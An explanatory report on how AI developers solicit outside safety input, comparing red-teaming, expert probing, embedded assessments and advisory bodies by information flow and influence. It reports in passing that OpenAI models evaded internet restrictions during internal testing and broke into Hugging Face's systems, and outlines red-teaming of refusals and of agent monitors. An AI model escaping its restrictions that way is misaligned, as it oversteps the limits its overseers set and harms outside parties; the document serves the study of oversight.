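# How AI developers solicit outside input on safety, and how accountable that participation is

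## What AI developers ask outsiders about safety, and why

AI developers, the companies that train and release advanced AI models, often ask outside specialists, research organisations, government institutes and members of the public for input on safety. Some try to make a model misbehave. Others check the developer's evidence or comment on its policies, and since 2026 a few have worked inside developers' offices with access to internal systems. The developer normally decides whom to ask, what to show them and what to do with their input.

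### The decisions at stake

A developer makes safety decisions well before the public sees a model. Its staff use new models early for programming and research, so it has to decide what those models may access inside the company. It then decides whether to release a model, to which customers, and with what safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring accounts for misuse. After release, it decides how to respond to reported failures and whether an update changes the model enough to require new tests.

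For the most serious of these decisions, most leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches set thresholds. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the developers' own account of the usual procedure. Employees first test whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with making a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests how well they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. Outsiders can contribute at either stage, but internal teams run both.

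The frameworks commit developers to very little on outside evaluation and leave each company to decide whether to ask for it. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible".

The public learns about outside tests mostly from the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found the reporting sparse. Some developers mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms, many left out the methods, and in some cases a developer did not name an evaluator it had used, so readers could not ask the evaluator what it found.

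### Why developers ask

AI developers ask outsiders about safety partly because they lack some of the necessary knowledge. Few software companies employ people who have cultured a dangerous virus, and some of the information about weapons that testers need is classified. The Frontier Model Forum cites both gaps, and adds that outsiders can provide extra staff when a company has a lot to test at once.

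Blind spots are harder to fix by hiring. Brundage and colleagues point to research on groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and talk one another out of heeding warnings. People who designed a test are also poorly placed to notice what it fails to measure. There is some evidence that asking outsiders helps. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems before release, which developers then dealt with. These cases show that outside testing can work, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, because they are only the ones somebody was willing to make public.

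Developers also seek outside input to gain credibility. A company that declares its own model safe stands to earn money if people believe it, and launch dates put pressure on its safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. Customers, investors and insurers therefore have reason to prefer an outside opinion. OpenAI lists trust as one of its aims, alongside better evidence. These aims can conflict, because a developer learns more from an outsider who finds many flaws but gains more trust from a well-publicised favourable report.

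Governments have also pushed for outside testing. In October 2023, President Biden said that companies must share "rigorous independent test results" with the US government, TIME reported. That month he also signed an executive order on the subject, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The pressure returned in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside computer systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) attributes the latest promises from Anthropic and OpenAI to public and political pressure.

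### The forms that outside input takes

OpenAI's own classification is a useful place to start. In November 2025 the company sorted its outside assessments into three forms, in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025):

- independent evaluations, in which an outside laboratory applies its own methods to an early version of a model and reaches its own view of what the model can do;
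- methodology reviews, in which outsiders examine how OpenAI itself tests for a risk and interprets the results;
- probing by subject-matter experts, who try the model on tasks from their own field and rate how much it helps.

OpenAI arranged independent capability tests for GPT-5, a model it released in 2025. They covered long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other things. Two other forms of outside input are expert probing and methodology review. Methodology review is one kind of invited review, which covers any case in which outsiders judge the developer's own methods, evidence or conclusions about risk.

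OpenAI counts external red-teaming separately from expert probing. In red-teaming, outsiders try to make a model or its safeguards fail so that the developer learns how they fail. OpenAI explains in a footnote that red-teaming stress-tests particular safeguards and supplies material for building later tests, whereas expert probing helps estimate what a model can do. In practice, the same person may do both within an hour. For example, a virologist who asks a model to help plan an experiment is probing it, but if the model refuses and she starts looking for a phrasing that gets around the refusal, she is red-teaming.

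The classification is also fairly new. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises an October 2024 workshop at which OpenAI's Lama Ahmad also listed three forms of third-party evaluation, but the first was red-teaming and the third was research that OpenAI supported to improve the field. Counts of a company's "third-party assessment" therefore depend on the year and on who is counting.

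Developers also seek outside input in forms that are not among OpenAI's three. In framework feedback, a developer invites comments on its safety framework or on its rules for how models should behave. An advisory council is a standing group that a developer consults on some subject. OpenAI has one on well-being, and it also has a network of physicians who advise it on health. In a public-input exercise, a developer uses surveys or organised discussion to ask ordinary people what they think a model should do. OpenAI's "collective alignment" projects are exercises of this kind.

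The newest form of outside input is the embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to internal systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues describe the intended access as "employee-like", roughly what a company's own risk assessors have. This access is useful because some risks depend on what happens inside the company. An outsider who sends questions to a model over the internet can learn how it answers but not whether anyone reads the alerts when the company's own AI agents misbehave.

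### Uninvited research and legal inspection

Developers ask for all of these forms of input, but much outside scrutiny of AI reaches them unrequested. Anyone with an account can test a released model and publish the results. At the 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described attacks that made models reveal personal information from their training data, and others that extracted parts of a commercial model. He said that professional computer security testers have rules about whom to tell and when, but that he had nothing comparable to follow for AI.

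Uninvited researchers choose their own questions and need nobody's approval to publish. But they usually have only the access that customers have, and they take risks that invited participants do not. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), people who probe models may lose access to them or face legal threats, which has led to calls for a safe harbour to protect good-faith research.

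Bug bounties fall somewhere between the two. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who report flaws. The developer issues the invitation and decides which kinds of flaw qualify, but in open programmes it does not choose who responds. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found, for instance, that Google defines four categories of prompt attack (inputs written to manipulate a model) but accepts only three in its reward programme. Anthropic's bounty for model safety was open only to people it had invited.

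A company cannot decline an inspection required by law. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers have long had inspectors on site under statute, but AI developers mostly have not. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 legal provisions and found that ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because they offer a choice. Illinois, an early case of required outside inspection, will mandate yearly audits of large developers by outsiders from 2028.

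Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some models before release, but they do so by agreement with the developer, so their testing is still solicited input rather than inspection.

### First, second and third parties

Evaluators are usually classified by their distance from the developer, in terms borrowed from contracts. Longpre and colleagues define first-party evaluation as in-house, second-party evaluation as the work of contractors, and third-party evaluation as independent of the developer. An evaluator who works unpaid but at the developer's invitation and on its terms is also a second party. An organisation's label depends on the job and can change from one month to the next. For example, an organisation that tests a released model unasked, through an ordinary account, is a third party, but it becomes a second party when it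 signs an agreement to test the next model before release.

Few people in the industry use the strict definition of a third party. In survey answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI called organisations that it had given early access to a model "independent third party labs". OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, although some decline, and its contracts give it a say over what they publish. Under the strict definition, they are second parties. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) defines a third party even more loosely, as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which on its face would include a colleague from another department.

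The label matters because someone who reads that a model has passed "third-party" tests may well assume that the tester chose what to examine and was free to report it. Kalkar and colleagues find that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI published a list in September 2026 of what it wants outside assessors to test, and principles for them to follow. A client is entitled to do that, but it is a reason to call the assessors second parties, even when they are skilled, candid and critical.

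### A short history

Developers asked outsiders for advice on ethics before they asked them to test models. In 2016, DeepMind's health division appointed a panel of independent reviewers, which published yearly reports until Google took over the division. Google announced an advisory council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it in early April, after employees protested about one of its members.

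Outside testing of models became prominent with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since that launch. It also recruited outside specialists to attack GPT-4. One of the testers was the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, an evaluator said the threshold then in use was whether a model could plausibly copy itself and keep running without help, assuming no human tried to stop it. The evaluators were still drafting standards for when they might tell a laboratory not to release a model.

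Over the next two years a small group of specialist evaluators grew up. The names that recur most often are these:

- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, and also reviews developers' reports on risk.
- Apollo Research, founded in 2023, tests for what Apollo Research (2024) calls deceptively aligned AI systems, roughly models that appear to share their developer's aims and do not.
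- Transluce investigates how models and AI agents behave. Its work at OpenAI, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains, concerns whether the company's own tests pick up deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by a trick).
- SecureBio tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, and is known for an examination in practical virology.
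- The AI Security Institute and CAISI are the British and American government bodies for testing AI.

By 2025 such groups routinely tested OpenAI's models before release. Across the field, however, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators still had only the access of an ordinary user, and that a few developers accounted for most of the work done with greater access.

The tests also came late. Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders often received the final version of a model shortly before its release, when employees might already have been using it for months. Tests of a finished product could not have caught an incident in 2026, when OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

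Outside assessors had already begun working inside AI developers. Charnock and colleagues date the first embedded assessment to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The heads of both developers promised in September to host such assessors. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the company's first pilots. Within two days, NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that safety researchers had complained that the access offered was much narrower than promised.

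## Classifying outside input by information flow and influence

How much information a developer and outsiders share with each other is separate from how much the developer's decisions change as a result. In November 2026, safety researchers objected to OpenAI's embedded assessments because the assessors would see less than the company had promised. Even complete access would not have guaranteed that OpenAI would act on the assessors' findings.

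Miranda Bogen points out in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that people use "red teaming", "auditing", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. A useful classification therefore has to be based on information flow (who tells what to whom among the developer, the outside participants and the public) and influence, rather than on these names.

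### Three directions of flow

Researchers who study public involvement in government encountered the same confusion earlier. Rowe and Frewer (2005), in *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms*, listed more than a hundred named methods and found the names unreliable. An early American article used "citizen panel" for a small group that deliberates, while in Britain a "citizens' panel" came to mean a large standing sample of people who answer surveys. The three "public meetings" in another study were actually one meeting, a set of fifty meetings and a pair of workshops.

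Rowe and Frewer therefore sorted the methods by the direction in which information moves between the public and the sponsor, the party that commissions the exercise:

- In public communication, the sponsor conveys information to the public. It does not seek feedback, and if people send some anyway, it has no procedure for dealing with it beyond perhaps recording it.
- In public consultation, members of the public convey information to the sponsor, in a process that the sponsor started. The two sides have no formal dialogue, and the sponsor takes the answers to represent opinions that people already hold.
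- In public participation, the two sides exchange information. They talk, usually in a group, and the talk "serves to transform opinions" among both the sponsors and the public participants.

An exercise can meet the definition of participation without anyone from the sponsor present, as long as participants receive additional information from the sponsor before they respond. This definition is much narrower than the everyday meaning of "participation", which includes anyone who fills in a form, so the term "exchange" is less likely to be misunderstood.

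A developer that asks a hundred biologists to rate a model's answers on a five-point scale learns what they already think of such answers. If the developer also explains its safeguards and lets the biologists question the engineers, some biologists may revise their ratings and some engineers may revise their plans.

Rowe and Frewer judge a method by how much relevant information it gets from the people who have it to the people who need it. Participants may supply too little information or get it wrong, some of it may be lost on the way, and the recipient may misread it or attend to only part of it. The design of the exercise affects all of this: how the sponsor selects participants, whether they can ask for more information, whether they meet face to face, whether a facilitator draws them out, whether there is a set way of combining their views, and whether they can answer in their own words.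 A biologist who is given only a rating scale, for example, can't explain that the question was the wrong one.

### A third party in the diagram

Rowe and Frewer's diagram has two parties, the sponsor and representatives of the public. A diagram for AI safety needs a third, because the outsider who exchanges information with the developer usually does not represent the public. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed twelve people about public participation in commercial AI laboratories, nine of them industry practitioners. The method the interviewees mentioned most often was consulting people outside the company, who were generally experts in some field. Two interviewees said that companies often bring in experts in place of laypeople. Twelve interviews from 2022 and early 2023 are thin evidence, but the growth of specialist evaluators since then has hardly made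 the outsiders more like the general public.

A virologist who tests a model under a confidentiality agreement may have a long and frank exchange with the developer while the public neither says nor learns anything. This looks like the fullest kind of participation on the two-party diagram because the diagram omits the public. Adding the public as a third party gives three links to examine. A link is open if the receiver can get whatever the sender knows about the matter, filtered if somebody selects what passes, and closed if nothing passes.

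| Link | Open | Filtered | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and outsider | The outsider reads internal documents and questions staff freely | The developer chooses which documents and staff the outsider sees | The outsider has only what any customer has |
| Outsider and public | The outsider publishes its findings and its reasons | The developer can remove passages before publication | A confidentiality agreement forbids the outsider to speak |
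| Developer and public | Anyone can inspect the developer's evidence | The developer publishes its own selection | The developer publishes nothing |

Each link also runs in two directions, which can differ. For example, a developer may accept every finding a tester sends but never tell the tester what it did with them.

Some filtering is sensible, since a full account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers, but it matters a great deal who does it. *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead if its results are reported selectively or unclearly, and that the danger grows because developers have an interest in favourable results. A redaction right lets the developer do the filtering, by giving it the contractual power to remove material from an outsider's report before publication.

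Outsiders sometimes also limit what the developer can see. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to staff at Google DeepMind, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The staff expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. Hiding the prompts protects sensitive material and makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the test.

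### Facts, analysis and private evidence

The three links show who communicates with whom, but not what kind of work the outsider does. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed several distinctions between kinds of work in a post on the forum LessWrong about what people call third-party risk assessment. He says the one that comes up most is between generating facts and analysing evidence. Outsiders generate facts when they test whether a model can do something dangerous or whether an intruder can get into the company's network. They analyse evidence when they judge what facts, mostly produced by other people, imply about risk. METR did this when it reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models.

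Shlegeris thinks the skills differ so much that it is not obvious any organisation should do both. In his view, somebody who judges a company's overall risk works several steps away from any single test and would gain little from working alongside the people who test the network. He also expects that outsiders need to produce only a small share of the relevant facts themselves, with the company reporting the rest, and he finds it odd that Brundage and colleagues, among others, treat the two activities together. However, an analyst who can order new tests depends less on the company having looked in the right places than one who works only from the company's facts. METR combined the two activities in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

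His other main distinction is whether an assessor's published conclusion relies on facts that the report leaves out. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", though he means no criticism by the term and expects to replace it. Stating a fact that readers cannot check does not count, because they need only believe that the assessor is not lying. But if she writes that things look fine on the basis of undisclosed facts, readers must also trust her judgement about evidence they have never seen.

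The secrets may belong to the assessor or the developer. In his classification of existing work, teams that test for dangerous capabilities typically withhold material of their own, while the METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems protected Anthropic's information. CAISI withheld neither kind when it evaluated DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In his table, assessors who only analyse evidence never withhold secrets of their own, presumably because they have no test questions to protect.

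An assessor can avoid the problem by using only information that readers already have. Anyone can then check the reasoning, but the assessment leaves out whatever the company will not disclose. Shlegeris considers this the central choice between the two strategies and gives no general answer. The choice depends largely on what the assessment is for. Reports that let readers compare companies put pressure on the worst of them, but a company that expects to be ranked has reason to share less. METR deliberately made its *Frontier Risk Report* very hard to use for comparisons.

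Assessors also have to decide how to score a company that refuses them information. If they make their best guess, a company whose practices are worse than they expect benefits from withholding information. Assuming the worst rewards openness, but the scores then no longer reflect the assessors' best estimates. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers on safety, at first marked Google down on security because the company disclosed little about it. According to Shlegeris, some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the ratings less credible.

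An assessment can also cover either how adequately a developer handles today's risks or whether it is on course to handle later ones. Today's risks may stay minor until shortly before they become severe, so even an accurate report that they are well handled can be nearly useless. Assessing preparedness, however, requires contested assumptions about where the technology is going.

### What counts as influence

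Rowe and Frewer deliberately left influence out of their typology. They count it under fairness, and argue that no method is fair or unfair in itself. If a citizens' jury goes wrong because its sponsor slants the evidence or ignores the verdict, for example, the fault lies with the sponsor rather than the method. This is a reasonable way to sort methods, but it puts a jury whose verdict a government adopts in the same category as one whose verdict is ignored, so information flow cannot be the only axis.

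Influence is the degree to which a developer's decision would have been different without the outside input. Applying this counterfactual definition requires identifying a decision, establishing what the developer was going to do, and seeing what changed.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model with a filter that blocks dangerous chemistry questions, and an outside tester finds a way past the filter. If the developer delays the release by two weeks to repair the filter, the tester's influence is the delay and the better filter. If the company's own engineers had already found the same flaw and ordered the same repair, the tester had no influence, however good her work was.

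Attention, credit and agreement are easily mistaken for influence. A developer can listen carefully to a tester and thank her by name in the system card, and still release the model exactly as planned. Agreement is more misleading, because a developer that does what its advisers recommend may have intended to do it all along. A developer can also keep asking participants until they agree with it, without changing its plans. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues about a project in which the instruction was to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants.

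Outsiders can also influence a decision that goes against them. For example, they might urge a developer to cancel a model's release. If the developer releases it anyway, but sells it to only a few customers instead of to everyone as planned, the outsiders have still had a considerable effect.

The Frontier Model Forum says one purpose of outside assessments is to confirm a developer's safety claims. Such confirmation counts as influence only if the developer would have acted differently without it, for instance by withholding the model until an outside party endorsed the safety case.

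A counterfactual test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what the developer would have done without the input. The best available evidence is a dated record of the developer's plan before it received the input, along with the final decision and the reasons for it. Outsiders mostly don't have these records, and a developer that wants credit for listening has a motive to exaggerate how much the input changed its decision.

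The test needs care in two cases. In the first, two testers report the same flaw at the same time. The developer would have repaired it after either report alone, so each tester appears to have had no influence, although together they did. One should therefore ask about the influence of all the outside input combined before asking about any one person's share. In the second, a developer that expects outside testers next month may find and repair flaws beforehand, so that the testers find nothing. The developer acted because it expected the testers, not because of anything they reported, so the input to imagine away should be the whole testing arrangement.

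Participants can also have a way to influence decisions without changing any. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) presents an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects. It includes only projects with a documented mechanism through which affected people, community representatives or frontline workers can influence decisions, and it excludes user testing that had no such effect. This standard is stricter than a company's statement that it consulted people, but a reader would still need further evidence to know whether any decision changed.

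### Ladders and scales of power

The best-known scale in this field measures power. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, wrote about American federal programmes for poor city neighbourhoods, and ranked forms of participation by "the extent of citizens' power in determining the end product". Her eight rungs, from the bottom, are:

1. manipulation, in which officials use committees of citizens to engineer support;
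2. therapy, in which they set out to cure the participants of supposed faults;
3. informing;
4. consultation;
5. placation, in which citizens may advise but officials keep the right to decide;
6. partnership, in which the two sides negotiate and share decisions;
7. delegated power, in which citizens hold a majority of seats or a veto;
8. citizen control, in which they run the programme.

Arnstein classed the bottom two rungs of her ladder as nonparticipation and the next three as tokenism. People on those three rungs may be heard, but they "lack the power to insure that their views will be heeded".

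The word "insure" matters because the ladder ranks how secure people's influence is, and people can have a good deal of influence that isn't secure. In an example from Arnstein's article, planners in Denver assumed that residents who bought from overpriced local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the classes and agreed to create credit institutions instead. This was consultation, on the fourth rung, and it passes the counterfactual test easily. But the residents would have had no recourse if the planners had kept to their original plan.

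The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory data stewardship* (2021) drew on more than a hundred case studies of how organisations involve people in decisions about data. It turned the ladder into five levels, each with a promise from the organisation. An organisation that informs people promises to tell them how it uses their data. One that consults them promises to listen, acknowledge their concerns and report how their input affected the outcome. Involving people means working with them so that decisions directly reflect their concerns, and collaborating means taking their advice as far as possible. Empowering people means letting them decide and helping them carry out their decisions.

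These levels measure what an organisation has promised to do, which one can check against what it does. The Ada Lovelace Institute puts model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses and performance, under informing. It defines involving using Arnstein's description of placation, in which people advise and the powerful decide. The institute therefore treats as a respectable option an arrangement that Arnstein's scale treats as a sham.

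A third scale, from *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (Fung, 2006), measures the connection between what participants say and what the authorities do. At the lowest of its five steps, participants learn something or satisfy a sense of duty but expect no effect on policy. At the second, communicative influence, they affect the authorities' decisions through public opinion. The third step is advice and consultation, the fourth is shared government, and the fifth is direct authority, as in a New England town meeting whose votes become policy.

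Fung's example of communicative influence is the 9/11 Commission. The US Congress created it to advise lawmakers, but in his view its power came mainly from the public interest and support that its report attracted. An AI evaluator with no authority over a developer can influence that developer in the same way if it is allowed to publish its findings.

Writers on AI have mostly used these scales to criticise. According to *The Right to AI* (2025), companies usually leave users at the level of informing or consultation at best. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports in the tokenistic middle of the ladder when nobody gains an enforceable right to influence decisions. These judgements about users and the public do not fully apply to specialists, because Arnstein was writing about people gaining power over decisions that affected them.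 A company that gave a professional evaluator a veto would put the evaluator on a high rung without moving the public up the ladder.

A method's name doesn't determine its rung on Arnstein's ladder either. Groves and colleagues mapped the methods their interviewees mentioned onto the ladder, and put surveys under non-participation and audits under citizen power. Arnstein had put attitude surveys under consultation, one band higher. An audit gives citizens power only if somebody has to act on the result.

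### Whether more power is always better

Fung criticises Arnstein for "improperly" combining a measurement of how much influence people have over a decision with a judgement about whether they should have more. He thinks that in some settings the public is better suited to a consultative role than to full control. His argument is somewhat persuasive for AI. A person who finds a way around a safeguard needs a reliable way to report it and someone competent to read the report, and a vote on the launch date would add little.

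Arnstein was more aware of the ladder's limits than the criticism may suggest. She admitted that it was a simplification, that neither citizens nor officials were a single bloc, and that the real world might have 150 rungs. In her abstract, she described the typology as "designed to be provocative". She also listed arguments that community control could cost more, divide public services, clash with professional standards and empower opportunists. She thought these arguments deserved an answer, and she answered with the claim by advocates of community control that everything else had failed. Her case for moving up the ladder thus rests largely on how officials had behaved when they kept the power.

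Dean (2017), in *Beyond radicalism and resignation*, argues that ladders assume a single view of what participation is for. He thinks typologies based on design features, such as those of Rowe and Frewer and of Fung, avoid that mistake but cannot show which goals are worth having. He proposes four modes, each with its own justification. In knowledge transfer, decision-makers collect information from people who have it, then make the decision themselves. In collective decision-making, everyone affected decides together as equals. In choice and voice, people press their own interests, for example by complaining or switching to another provider. In arbitration and oversight, impartial outsiders settle a dispute or check the authorities, because nobody can count on the authorities to be neutral.

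Most outside input to AI developers is knowledge transfer. On Dean's account this can be entirely legitimate, but the justification assumes that the decision-makers are experts serving the common interest. A company with competitors and a launch date also has its own interests. Good knowledge transfer will satisfy people who trust the company to put safety first, but others will want oversight. Oversight requires that the selection of participants not bias the result, and that the organisation be obliged at least to respond to their conclusions. Embedded assessments fall between the two, because their purpose is close to oversight but the developer chooses the participants.

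*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) presents a scale that measures how much power over a given matter has passed from an authority that can act alone to a democratic process, and a separate tool that helps people decide how much is appropriate. At the first level above unilateral rule, the authority decides when to start a process and what it will cover, and interprets the recommendations before turning them into rules.

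### The two axes together

Placing influence on an axis requires grading what an arrangement secures before the outcome of a particular case is known. Four grades are enough. An arrangement secures no influence if it has no place for input. Influence is discretionary if the developer can ignore the input without consequences, and pressured if ignoring it has adverse consequences, as when an outsider is free to publish its disagreement. It is binding if the developer cannot go ahead against the outsider's decision.

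| Exercise | Information flow | Influence secured | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published system card | Developer to public | None | The developer reports after deciding and asks for nothing back |
| Red-team contract | Mainly outsider to developer | Discretionary | The developer learns how its safeguards fail and chooses which failures to repair |
| Expert survey | Outsider to developer | Discretionary | The developer writes the questions, pools the answers and interprets them |
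| Methodology review | Exchange | Discretionary, or pressured if reviewers may publish | Reviewers can question the methods, but only publicity makes their doubts costly to dismiss |
| Comment form | Outsider to developer | Discretionary | Anyone may write in, and the developer need not reply |
| Advisory council | Exchange | Discretionary | Members discuss and advise, and the developer keeps the right to decide |
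| Embedded assessment | Exchange, with the most access | Discretionary, or pressured if assessors may publish | Assessors learn far more than other outsiders, but their knowledge does not oblige the developer to act |
| Binding veto | Any direction | Binding | A refusal is enough, with or without discussion |

The table places typical arrangements, and a single contract clause can change a placement. Outsiders who do an embedded assessment learn far more about the developer than those who fill in a comment form, but the arrangement may not give them any more influence. Their influence usually rises from discretionary to pressured when they can reach the public, because an assessor who can publish can make it embarrassing for the developer to ignore her. Fung calls this communicative influence, and it is weaker when the developer can redact what the assessor publishes.

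### Hard cases

A developer might meet with specialists every month, show them internal test results and answer all their questions, and both sides might change their views about how the model behaves. But if the company set the launch date and the safeguards before the first meeting and never changed either, the specialists had no influence on that release.

Arnstein describes a meeting like this in Providence, Rhode Island. Elected representatives of a neighbourhood that was half black and half white spent an hour discussing where to put six playgrounds. Several of the black members objected that four would go to the white district and only two to the black one. An official replied at length about costs per square foot. Most of the residents did not follow the explanation, but they endorsed the plan. Almost all of these representatives were attending three to five meetings a week.

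Specialists who fail to change one release may learn enough about the company to change the next, or may use what they learned in public debate if their contracts allow it. A finding of "no influence" therefore has to be limited to a specific decision and period.

Outside input can also have great influence with little exchange of information. Suppose a remote tester sends a developer one message reporting that the model supplied a missing step in making a chemical weapon. The developer never replies or meets with the tester, but it compares the finding with the threshold in its safety framework and cancels the release. Classified by information flow, this is minimal consultation, though few advisory councils could have as much influence.

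The tester's finding had consequences because of the threshold. CDT (2025), a digital-rights organisation in Washington, observes that assessment against a defined standard can be highly effective at prompting action, from voluntary fixes to control over market access. A vague remark that the model seemed worrying would probably have had much less effect. Even so, the tester's influence is only discretionary, because the company set the threshold itself and can change it.

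Law can give outside input more influence. According to MINT Research, Illinois will require compliance audits from 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must also publish summaries. By themselves, these duties make an auditor harder to ignore but do not give it a veto.

An outsider with a veto over a release can still lack the information to use it well. If they see only the evidence that the developer selects, they will tend to approve whatever that evidence makes look safe. Arnstein quotes consultants who found that residents who wrote neighbourhood plans had too little time and too little independent technical help to produce anything but very traditional ones.

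Residents in Philadelphia did better, negotiating an agreement that the planning agency could not send a plan to the city council until their organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences. They also obtained more than $20,000 a month from the same agency to pay for their own planners, organisers and other technicians.

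## External red-teaming and expert probing

OpenAI has run external red-teaming campaigns since 2022, when it released the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's method. The Frontier Model Forum has described how its member firms, which include Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, approach the same work.

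### How a campaign runs

OpenAI's staff initially choose which risks to examine because they have seen results that outsiders have not. They consider early test results, problems with previous models, the likely uses of the new one and the areas where they expect it to have improved. They also write questions for each area. In computer security, for example, they ask whether the model changes the speed, cost or expertise that an attack requires. Testers can add to the list as they work, but a danger that no employee thought of will be examined only if a tester looks for it.

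OpenAI recruits external red-teamers according to the risks it wants to test. For GPT-4, it gave priority to natural scientists, computer security specialists and people who study whether models seek power. For DALL-E 3, it put more weight on experience with disinformation and with bias in images. It also recruited a standing network of experts to consult at several stages of a model's life, and gave priority to applicants from a wide range of countries and fields. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors should also show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any.

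The company then decides which version of the model the testers will use. Ahmad and colleagues describe four options:

- A version without safeguards shows what the underlying model can do, but it is harder to use, and further training may make the findings obsolete.
- A version with some safeguards lets testers find out whether the model refuses dangerous requests, while there is still time to design the other defences.
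- A nearly finished version includes filters and other defences around the model, though it may lack the monitoring and account bans that real users face.
- The released product has everything in place, but by then the public is using it too.

The choice of which version to test can limit what a red-teaming campaign can change. CAISI, the US government's testing body, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and runs programs for its user. According to OpenAI, CAISI used that access to learn how the system was built, then red-teamed the released version.

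The instructions testers receive in an exploratory campaign may cover little more than how to use the interface and which risks interest the company. A structured campaign gives each tester an imagined attacker to play, a topic and a format for the results. The interface also affects what testers find. API access allows automated attacks, the ordinary product shows what a customer would see, and a specialised platform can display two models' answers side by side. The Frontier Model Forum recommends telling testers exactly which content the model is supposed to withhold and which weaknesses the developer already knows about, so that they don't spend their time rediscovering them.

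For each finding, a tester typically records the prompt, the answer, the kind of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating. The work can be unpleasant because testers have to think like attackers and read what the model produces. Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. They also point out that many testers have research or business interests of their own, and that early access gives them an advantage over competitors who were not invited.

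Microsoft relies more on its own employees. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), Microsoft's AI Red Team tested GPT-5 for several weeks before release. The team used more than 70 Microsoft specialists and a program that extended the tests to almost a million conversations across 18 kinds of harm. Victoria Westerhoff, who was leading the team in 2024, said at the workshop summarised by Stanford HAI that the team brings in outside experts on particular harms. Microsoft therefore uses outsiders to fill gaps in an internal team, whereas OpenAI's external campaigns consist of outsiders from the start.

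### From findings to fixes and tests

OpenAI's staff check whether an existing policy covers each example that testers report and, if so, whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they must either write one or decide they want the model to behave differently. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. They say OpenAI considers the results carefully, but describe no procedure for testers to contest its decisions.

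Some findings lead directly to fixes. Testers got past an early DALL-E system's defences against producing sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened them before release. When other testers tried the spoken version of GPT-4o, it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI added a safeguard that detects departures from the preset voice, built a test for the fault and described both in the system card.

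Developers can also turn findings into automated tests, which are much easier to repeat than a red-teaming campaign. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like the ones testers had written. It then used GPT-4 to check whether the system refused each request or rewrote it into something harmless. OpenAI could run the same test on any later version within hours, without recalling the testers.

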